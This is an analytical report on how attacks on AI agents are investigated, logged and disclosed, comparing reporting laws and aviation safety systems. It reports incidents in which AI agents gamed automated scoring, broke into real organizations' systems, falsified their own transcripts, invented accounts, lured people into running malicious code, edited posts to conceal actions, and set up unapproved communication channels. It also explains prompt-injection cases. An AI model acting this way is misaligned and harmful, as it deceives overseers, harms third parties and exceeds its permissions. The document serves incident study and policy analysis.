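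Three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research received the most complete data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

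Wijk and colleagues' data had gaps at first. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI searched instead for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check the larger set, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check is sensible, and few investigators report anything like it, but it covers only the board, so it wouldn't reveal an agent that had never posted there.

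The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

Access to the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. HiddenLayer, which had only files, found tools that went far beyond a search for answers and could have belonged to an intruder with much broader aims. A log of actions may therefore show what an agent did but not why. This is a serious gap in studying attacks on agents because an agent following a stranger's hidden instruction can take the same actions as one misbehaving without an attacker.

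A compromised agent may alter any record it can write to, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. A log kept by the system that receives the agent's requests, such as a bank, mail server or database, is therefore usually better evidence. The agent normally has no permission to change that log, which contains what arrived rather than what the agent reported sending. The log rarely contains the reason for a request, so an investigator also needs the agent's trace and can check it against the log.

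Few victims could repeat this reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used AI agents to analyse them. The analysis agents made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. The intrusion also left many traces, with hundreds of agents active for days. A hijacked office assistant might leave only one email and one web request as evidence, and the company might have nobody to look for them.

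### Searching old runs

Stored traces can reveal an attack long after it happened, if someone has a reason to search them. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. These were also attacks by agents. The earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026), so the evidence had existed for about three months before anyone looked. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the April evidence.

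The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the review examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Unlike most counts in public catalogues, this one has a denominator, but the resulting figure still isn't the true rate because nobody has published the search's detection rate. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet from inside the tests. Such a search should be good at finding this type of incident but poor at finding others, such as a false entry in an agent's memory.

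The transcripts may also have looked harmless to anyone who read them earlier. Anthropic explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A reader would have seen what looked like a model attacking a practice target, as instructed. They would probably have had to check where the network traffic went to find out that the target was real.

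Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This matters because a second review limited to the six known runs could not reveal anything the first had missed.

Logs are harder to search for an attack when the agent is allowed to use the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI test. According to Mondaq, the agent invented accounts to make it look as if other people supported it, and sent messages to real people to get them to run malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. In Anthropic's tests, any contact with the internet was suspicious, so investigators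 could search for it. In AISI's test, the same search would also have returned permitted activity, so reviewers had to judge what the agent did with its access. Attacks on agents at work are more like AISI's case, because reading email and opening web pages is part of the agent's job.

AISI's records also had weaknesses. The agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after a person challenged it, so independent copies of the posts became important. Several agents also used credentials that earlier agents had left behind, so an investigator who identified agents by their credentials would have mistaken several agents for one.

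### The price of fuller logs

Storing more text is fairly cheap. A company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, with 200,000 tokens of text in each (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters in English), would store 8 gigabytes a day. Six months of logs would take about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Screenshots and repeated copies of the same context would take more room. Reading the logs costs much more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues' computing cost roughly $300 per transcript, although their transcripts were exceptionally long.

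Privacy is a stronger objection to complete logging. An agent's context contains whatever the agent has read, so a complete log for an office assistant gradually becomes a second copy of the staff's email, including messages from outsiders who never agreed to be logged. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that full logging conflicts with this principle and that researchers have not yet studied the trade-off in depth.

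The log also becomes a target, because an attacker who gets into it can read the secrets collected there without having to trick the agent into revealing them. The experts' list includes authentication tokens, which work like temporary passwords. HiddenLayer found live credentials, including one with no expiry date, in the files that agents had left in public. A company can reduce this risk by recording which token the agent used without storing the token itself.

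Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might target a system with a reporting duty just to get confidential information published in the report. They therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. This answers part of the privacy objection, because a company can keep the full trace private and publish only a few general categories, but it doesn't protect the stored trace from theft.

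The best compromise is probably to keep some records longer than others. A company could store the full context for a few weeks, encrypted and where the agent can't change it, and keep it longer if an alarm goes off. It could keep tool calls and hashes of outside documents for a year or more, and the source of each memory entry for as long as the entry exists. With these records, the investigator in the invoice example would have found the January email. But suppose the agent had instead read a malicious web page in January and sent out a file at once, without saving anything to memory. By September she would have had a record of the file being sent and a hash of the page, but no copy of the instruction.

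## Why do known attacks go unreported?

A company may find and understand an attack on its agent and still tell nobody, because a report mostly benefits other people. If an office agent leaks a file after reading a malicious email, a warning helps other companies look for the same email, but the company that gives it pays for the lawyers and the investigation and may get bad publicity. Suppose a report costs the company $50,000 and saves each of 1,000 other users of the agent $200 (these figures are invented). The report saves the others $200,000 in total, but the company is $50,000 better off keeping quiet unless somebody compels it to report or rewards it for doing so.

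### What a company weighs up

Much of the risk in reporting an attack is legal, because a customer who sues can use the company's report as evidence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), written by lawyers, advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings stay protected from disclosure in court. This is sensible for any one company, but other users of the same agent learn nothing from a protected report.

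Bad publicity can also lower a company's share price. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. A company therefore has a reason to warn investors in general terms that its agents could be attacked, but much less reason to disclose a specific attack.

A report detailed enough to be useful may also reveal confidential information. To explain how an injection worked, a company may have to describe its agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and some of those details would interest competitors or help future attackers.

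Even a company that wants to report an attack may not know whom to tell. One office agent can involve a model maker, a software vendor, a cloud host and the maker of a connected tool. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted contracts to cover incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities in more detail, and wanted common formats for reports. Companies may also tell only each other about an attack. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification of a government body from the ongoing sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. An attack that a company mentions only through such sharing can be missing from every public catalogue even if it is well known in the industry.

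An attack that does no visible harm is even easier to leave unreported. If a stranger has received a file but no customer complains, the staff can fix the vulnerability without telling anyone about the attack.

There are also good reasons to report attacks. A vendor can often fix a flaw that its customer can't, but only if the customer reports it. An outsider may publish the story first, making the company look as if it had something to hide. Researchers and security firms gain credit and customers from publishing, which helps explain why so many public records describe demonstrations. A victim that reports an attack may also learn that it is one of many. On 9 November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that records attackers' methods in standard terms. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains that this should help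 the agency connect incidents that look unrelated.

Compulsory disclosure can change behaviour as well as improve the record. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. But attacks on AI agents are much easier to miss than mining injuries, so a company that must publish the attacks it finds can report fewer by looking less hard.

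### Waiting for a repair

Some known attacks go unreported temporarily and on purpose. Security researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw first and publish the details once it is fixed, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The EchoLeak case is a good argument for it. If Aim Security had published the method in January 2025, attackers could have used it until Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and customers could not have fixed it themselves.

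The argument for silence is weaker when customers could protect themselves, such as by switching off a feature, because silence keeps them from doing so. It is also weaker once criminals are using the flaw, since they already know about it. The argument applies only to publication, so it gives a company no reason to hide an attack from the vendor or from people whose data was taken. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew in *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) that putting customers' safety first will often mean contacting users before telling the public. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators, and public summaries that leave out details an attacker could use.

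Prompt injection may have no complete fix. A vendor can block the route that one attack took, but the agent will still read trusted and untrusted text together, so a company that waits until its agent is safe from injection may never publish. A fixed deadline avoids this. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives vendors 90 days and then publishes even if the flaw remains unfixed.

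### Five reporting rules and one leaked file

Laws can encourage companies to report attacks by penalizing those that don't. The table compares five rules as of December 2026. Only the EU code and California's SB 53 apply in full.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73. Applies since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties are deferred | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No |
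| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Voluntary, but supports a binding duty under Article 55 | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53. In force since 1 January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, only anonymized yearly summaries |
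| New York's RAISE Act. Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only the office's yearly reports |
| US cyber incident rule, CIRCIA. Not in effect; terms are those of the 2024 proposal | Substantial cyber incidents | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | No, only anonymized summaries |

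To test these rules, suppose a furniture maker uses an ordinary office agent to handle its email. A stranger's message contains a hidden instruction, and the agent sends the stranger one customer's file, which contains her name, address and payment history. A technician finds the outgoing message a week later and works out what happened. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has misused the data.

Article 73 almost certainly doesn't apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. These are AI built into regulated products and systems intended for use in one of eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. General office work isn't on the list. An agent that sorts job applications might be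 high-risk, but then the company that provides the agent would have to report under Article 73. If the furniture maker identified a serious incident, a separate article would require it to inform the provider first and then the authorities.

The EU code also fails to cover the case, because it binds the companies that make the underlying models, and they may never hear about one leaked file. A company that did hear could reasonably decide that the leak was not a serious incident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern catastrophic risk and the developers of the most powerful models, so a leak that injures nobody is far below their thresholds.

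CIRCIA comes closest to requiring a report, because it covers compromised systems and losses of confidentiality, not just injuries. Under the proposed rule, a company has 72 hours to report after it reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A large manufacturer could belong to one of the 16 covered sectors, but the incident must also be substantial, and the exposure of a single customer's file probably isn't. Using the same trick to take a bank's whole customer list probably would trigger the rule. CISA estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). But CISA sent the final rule to the White House only on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk reports that it was still under review on 11 November.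 National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027.

All five rules therefore miss the leaked file, but data protection law may cover it. If the customer lives in the EU, the furniture maker generally must tell a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put her at risk. US states also have breach notification laws, which vary in what data they cover. The authority would record a data breach, and the company might describe the cause as an email sent to the wrong person. The reporting rate for such attacks could be high if it counts reports to data protection authorities and zero if it counts reports to AI regulators.

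### Why Article 73 hears of attacks late

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of the reporting duty, so that authorities can spot dangerous patterns while there is time to act. But Article 73 requires a report only after serious harm, so it gives authorities no warning of an attack that has compromised an agent but not yet caused such harm.

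For example, the false bank account sat in an agent's memory from January to September. If the company had found it in August, it would have had a compromise but no loss, and so nothing to report under Article 73, even if its agent had been high-risk. Yet a warning in August would have been useful to other companies that had received the same email. The September payment caused a loss, but the provider would still have had to judge whether it was serious enough to report.

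The provider would also have had to connect the loss to the AI system. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains that the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or finds one reasonably likely, and in any case within the deadline. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. This sensibly allows for slow investigations, but it doesn't help if the logs are gone and a typing mistake looks as likely as an attack.

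A reasonable argument for a high reporting threshold is that a regulator would learn very little from most reports of failed injections, and there could be a great many of them. Participants in the contest that He and Zharmagambetov describe made 272,000 attempts. But a rule could exclude failed attempts without limiting reports to serious harm. It could require companies to report confirmed compromises in which data left the company or the agent's memory changed, whether or not anyone had yet been hurt.

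The draft guidance is also poorly suited to attacks that spread. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that it assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple path from cause to harm. For example, a malicious email may pass through a mail assistant to a purchasing agent at another company, and do slight damage at each of 500 firms. Each firm's loss may be too small to report, even though the total is serious enough.

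It is also unclear which companies even this limited duty covers today. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk requirements in Chapter III don't apply until December 2027 for the eight listed areas and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Chapter III also contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so one could argue that few companies, or none, have to report under Article 73 yet. The duty to keep logs is in Chapter III too, so a company could have to report an incident before it has to keep the evidence for the report.

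Experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report even in the best-documented case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report at all. A company with less public attention on it than OpenAI could adopt Hennis's reading and not report an attack.

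### Attack or misbehaviour?

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued on 16 October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" because it is the Trump administration's name for AI. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions.

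The agencies apply this to prompt injection in a footnote. If an agent leaks a file because it followed instructions in a malicious email, they treat the action as instructed and don't class the injection as a cause of control incidents. The furniture maker's leak is therefore not a control incident, although the owner never wanted it. If the same agent had sent the file to a stranger because it decided that this would help it finish a task, the leak could have been one.

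The agencies define control incidents separately because they want a category for agents that go wrong without an attacker. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. The remedies also differ, since a developer may need to retrain or confine an agent that breaks rules by itself, while an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email needs better separation between instructions and data. Counting both kinds of failure together would make it impossible to tell whether attackers had become more active or agents less reliable.

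Attacks on agents that fall under the exclusion can still count as cybersecurity incidents. That definition covers events that actually or imminently jeopardize the confidentiality of information, so it includes the leaked file and even some near misses. It is much broader than Article 73 in this respect, but it creates few duties to report. According to MeriTalk, federal civilian agencies must already report cyber incidents, but CISA only encourages most other organizations to do so.

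A company whose agent followed instructions in a malicious email also has to rely on guidance that was written for ordinary computers and predates agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide and may split it into two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and one on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

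TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. The complaint is partly fair, because companies that use agents need guidance on injections at least as much as laboratories need guidance on misbehaviour. It is weaker as a criticism of the definition, because an investigator would learn very little from a single category that covered every bad outcome.

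A more serious difficulty is that a company has to know the cause of an incident before it can choose the category, and a log of the agent's actions may not reveal it. If the investigator never finds the malicious email, the company records the attack as misbehaviour by the agent. Cases with both causes are even harder to classify. For example, an injection may ask for one document, and the agent may then find a password and copy the whole archive without being told to. The agencies write that an injection is not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the company has to decide which cause mattered more.

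Whether an event is treated as an intrusion or as misalignment affects who hears about it. A security team that finds an intrusion may have to inform customers, insurers, a data protection authority or the police, while a research team that finds misalignment, where a model pursued something its developers did not intend, may treat it as a subject for further study. Under the new practices, as National Law Review summarizes them, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised and meet any legal duties. It should then voluntarily share AI-specific details with units at NIST and the NSA, and should publish information when a rule requires it.

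In an example from OpenAI that involved no attack, agents set up a lasting communication channel that nobody had approved. According to a security vendor's comment in Global Security Mag, OpenAI first classed this as misalignment instead of a security incident, so it became known only when researchers published their findings. The vendor sells access controls and has an interest in calling this a security incident, but its account is consistent with a wider gap in reporting rules. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) observes that OpenAI has no standard for reporting misbehaviour, and that an episode in which its agents used a wiki fell below the AI Act's threshold.

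The companies that label incidents have a stake in which label they choose. A developer may prefer to blame an outside attacker rather than call an incident misalignment and admit that its own model broke the rules. A company that only uses an agent may prefer to call an attack a software fault, because that sounds less like a failure to protect customers.

### How late and how incomplete are disclosures?

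Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 it held 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). The ledger covers mainly agents that did damage to others, so these figures describe how companies disclose incidents more than they describe attacks on agents.

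The 70 days include both the time before anyone noticed the problem and the time the company then waited to disclose it. A company that discovers an incident on day 69 and publishes it the next day has behaved very differently from one that has known since day one. The ledger would need to include the date of discovery to separate slow detection from slow reporting.

The median is also likely to be too low, because the ledger can't contain incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed. An incident that began after 21 August could be in the ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it in less than 70 days. Incidents with slower disclosures may be added later. Those that companies never disclose have no delay to measure, so the median excludes them.

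Even a prompt disclosure can leave out details that others need. Another company can't tell whether its own agent is affected if the model version is missing, and a cataloguer may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction without the root cause.

One of the longest delays involved a government agency. OpenAI's agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance payments, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. Here too the agents were the attackers, and the 84 days may include time before OpenAI knew of the breach. The delay still illustrates a limit of rules like CIRCIA, which require the organization that suffers an incident to report it. The victim has 72 hours from when it suspects a breach, but it may suspect nothing until somebody else tells it. By day 84, many companies would be close to deleting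 the relevant logs.

The same article mentions two other delays with different causes. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, so the company could not have reported it sooner. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, which could reflect slow detection, slow investigation or reluctance. The UK's AI Security Institute was quicker. It ran its tests in July and disclosed on 4 August, at most about five weeks later, that agents had taken unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had less to lose than a company because it is a public body with no product to sell and its investigators found no resulting harm.

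Allmendinger and colleagues looked for disclosure in filings by US-listed companies, which must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and can face legal liability for misleading statements. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

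The comparison matches incidents to warnings in company filings by type of risk, not by event. Language models sorted both into 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For example, a data leak by a company's agent counted as covered if the company warned of security vulnerabilities in its filings both before and after the leak, even if it never mentioned the leak. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

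| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed at either point. That share falls to 42% if the risks are sorted into seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. The share is substantial under all three definitions, but the exact figure of 50% is less reliable because it depends on how finely the risks are sorted.

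The share also varies greatly with who is harmed. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, a group that includes errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to the purpose of the filings, which is to protect investors. An attack on a company's own agent can cost it money, so lawyers have a reason to include the risk. The leaked customer file belongs to the better-covered group, system failures.

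A company can cover a risk well in its filings and still not report attacks. In its January 2026 annual report, Meta warns of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", but only as something that could happen. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study, and they revised their filings to describe what had happened after only about 1% of incidents. General warnings may also become less informative as more companies include them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research that found companies' warnings were associated with later breaches until 2011, when official guidance led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

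The study can't be used to estimate what share of attacks on agents are reported, because all 9,001 of its incidents come from public databases, which leave out any attack a company kept secret. Its figure of under 2% is the share of these public incidents that were reported by the company involved.

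## How do aviation and medicine find events that nobody reports?

Airlines and hospitals also depend on people to admit that something went wrong, and they have studied underreporting for decades. Both try to make it safe to report. They also count events without relying on reports, for example by searching recorded flight data or reading a random sample of patients' charts.

The American system for reporting mistakes in aviation grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974 after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but the TWA crew did not know about it. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, notes that the United pilots told their company, but that there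 was no mechanism for warning other airlines.

### Reporting a mistake to NASA

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of such mistakes and promised not to punish most people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, pilots and others had misgivings because the FAA also enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, to collect the reports instead. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes NASA as an independent third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

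A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form with details such as the altitude and weather, and describes what happened in their own words. The identification strip at the top of the form has the person's name and telephone number. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record.

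If a report describes a continuing hazard, ASRS analysts can send a warning without names to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, they sent an alert that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. The FAA office responsible confirmed the error and set a date for correcting it. ASRS can't order anyone to act on its alerts.

The analysts choose some reports for fuller study and may telephone the reporter to clear up details. They then send the identification strip back to the reporter and remove names and other identifying information from the record. They add the coded record to a public database and destroy the original report. After that, NASA no longer has the reporter's name, so nobody can obtain it from NASA or ask the reporter further questions.

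Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. First, a federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must use the returned strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

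People seem to trust this arrangement. *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* records more than 470,000 reports in the first 23 years, with no breach of confidentiality. NASA's 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, projects about 126,000 reports a year, including about 107,000 that airlines forward from their own reporting schemes. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

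A similar service for attacks on AI agents would be affordable, but it could not copy all of ASRS's rules. ASRS protects individuals from a regulator. A company whose agent leaked a file is more worried that its customers will sue, and a regulator can't promise that they won't. The exclusion of crimes would be an even bigger obstacle. Under the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS doesn't process reports about criminal offences and forwards them to the FAA and the Department of Justice. This makes sense when the reporter is the likely offender. But an attack on an agent is usually a crime committed by a stranger, so the same rule would exclude most of the events the service was meant to collect. The new service would have to exclude only crimes by the reporter.

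ASRS is voluntary, but mandatory reporting can also protect the people who report. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and others in aviation to report listed types of dangerous event within 72 hours, and sets up voluntary reporting for everything else. It protects people from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Pustozerova and colleagues point to its requirement that identifying details be removed, and suggest a similar approach for the EU's AI reporting duty. This might well persuade more companies to report the attacks they know about, but it wouldn't help find attacks that nobody has noticed.

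### Why two million reports don't give a rate

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its first years and 8,841 a month in 2023, about 22 times as many. Reports increased because there were more flights, more people knew about the scheme, and airlines began to forward reports electronically, not because flying became 22 times as dangerous. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, reports fell by 39% from the year before, to 65,656, but this doesn't mean that the remaining flights were safer.

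The FAA advises against using ASRS data for most questions about trends or the relative frequency of different events. Some people have never heard of the scheme, some groups in aviation are more willing to report than others, and people disagree about what is serious enough to mention. The promise of protection also affects what they report, because it gives someone who may have broken a rule a reason to report that a bystander doesn't have. The FAA says this motive is becoming less common as people gain confidence in the scheme.

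The accounts may also be inaccurate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify them. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' reports of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

Fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the public database. If near collisions make up a tenth of the database, that share depends partly on which events pilots chose to report and partly on which reports analysts chose to study. Nobody could calculate the risk of a near collision from the database, and the Agent Incident Registry has the same limit for the risk of using an agent.

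Charles Billings, who founded ASRS, thought the value of reports lay in carefully studying the stories people told, and that counting reports was of little use. A story can show why two competent people misunderstood each other, and one good story may be enough to get a chart corrected.

Doctors have had similar results. APSF's *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)*, an article from a US patient safety foundation, describes how reports drew attention to a dangerous complication of an endoscopic procedure. Doctors now commonly use carbon dioxide in the procedure to reduce the risk. The article says that voluntary reports can't fully determine how often the complication happens, but suggests that it may have become rarer, because few reports have come in over the past ten years. The change in practice is a success for the reporting system, but the small number of reports is much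 weaker evidence that the complication became rarer, because doctors may have stopped reporting a problem that their colleagues already knew about.

### Flight recorders, observers and a survey

An airliner's recorders store its speed, height, position and control settings throughout a flight. Many airlines copy these data after ordinary flights and use software to search them for anything outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast or a steep descent close to the ground. This can find a problem even if the crew didn't notice or report it. Because the software can check every flight with usable data, the airline also knows how many flights were checked and can calculate how often a problem occurs. The EU requires operators of large airliners to monitor flights this way, while in the US it is voluntary.

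Flight data can prove that an aircraft came in too fast but may not explain that a controller had asked the crew to hurry. The software also detects only events for which someone has set a limit. An airline therefore needs its pilots' reports to understand the recorded events and to learn which limits to add.

Airlines also place trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights, a practice called line operations safety audits. The observer notes the crew's errors and how the crew dealt with them, and the airline agrees not to discipline anyone over the notes. An observer can record an error that neither pilot noticed and can often see why it happened. But pilots may fly more carefully when they are being watched, and an airline can observe only a small share of its flights.

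NASA tried a third method, asking pilots directly. Its survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), went to more than 29,000 pilots between April 2001 and December 2004 (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). Interviewers asked pilots how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents of various kinds they had seen. ASRS receives reports only from people who decide to write in, whereas researchers running a survey choose whom to ask. The National Academies explains that if researchers choose pilots by a known random process, they can draw conclusions about all pilots and say how uncertain those conclusions are.

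The survey's designers still used the reporting system to help decide what to ask. They consulted ASRS analysts and existing safety databases, and held discussions with 37 airline pilots, according to the National Academies. The analysts had read thousands of voluntary reports and knew what could go wrong in a cockpit, although they couldn't tell from the reports how often it did.

NASA ended the survey without publishing the results. In 2007 it refused the Associated Press's request for the data, partly because it thought publication could damage the airlines' business and public confidence in them. It released an edited version after criticism in Congress. NASA had promised pilots confidentiality, and the details of a rare event can identify a crew, so some editing was justified. Protecting the airlines' business was a much worse reason to withhold data, because NASA's value to aviation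 safety came from its independence.

The editing also removed information that researchers needed. One release left out the number of flight legs (single trips from take-off to landing), and the National Academies points out that nobody could calculate rates for several types of event without it. NASA also altered or removed some unusually high answers without giving outsiders enough information to judge the effect.

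Some of those answers were hard to believe. One question asked how often the pilot had landed while another aircraft was on the same runway or crossing it. According to the National Academies, 240 pilots reported a total of 928 such landings, but about 20 of them accounted for 497, and one claimed 100. If those 20 or so pilots misunderstood the question or exaggerated, the true rate may be less than half the survey's figure. On another question, 11 pilots supplied 338 of the 350 events. Many pilots also gave round numbers, as people do when they can't remember exactly.

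The National Academies recommended against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. They found no evidence that the survey team had planned its analysis or checked early answers for problems. Doing so might have exposed the strange runway figures early enough to reword the question. A good sample removes the error that comes from people choosing whether to report, but it can't correct faulty memories. Surveys of cyberattack victims have the same problem.

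### The near misses at Reagan National

Records that don't depend on anyone's report are useful only if somebody examines them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, then checked existing records to see how often helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there.

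Between October 2021 and December 2024, the NTSB counted 15,214 encounters in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. That is about one encounter for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period. In 85 of these encounters, or about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

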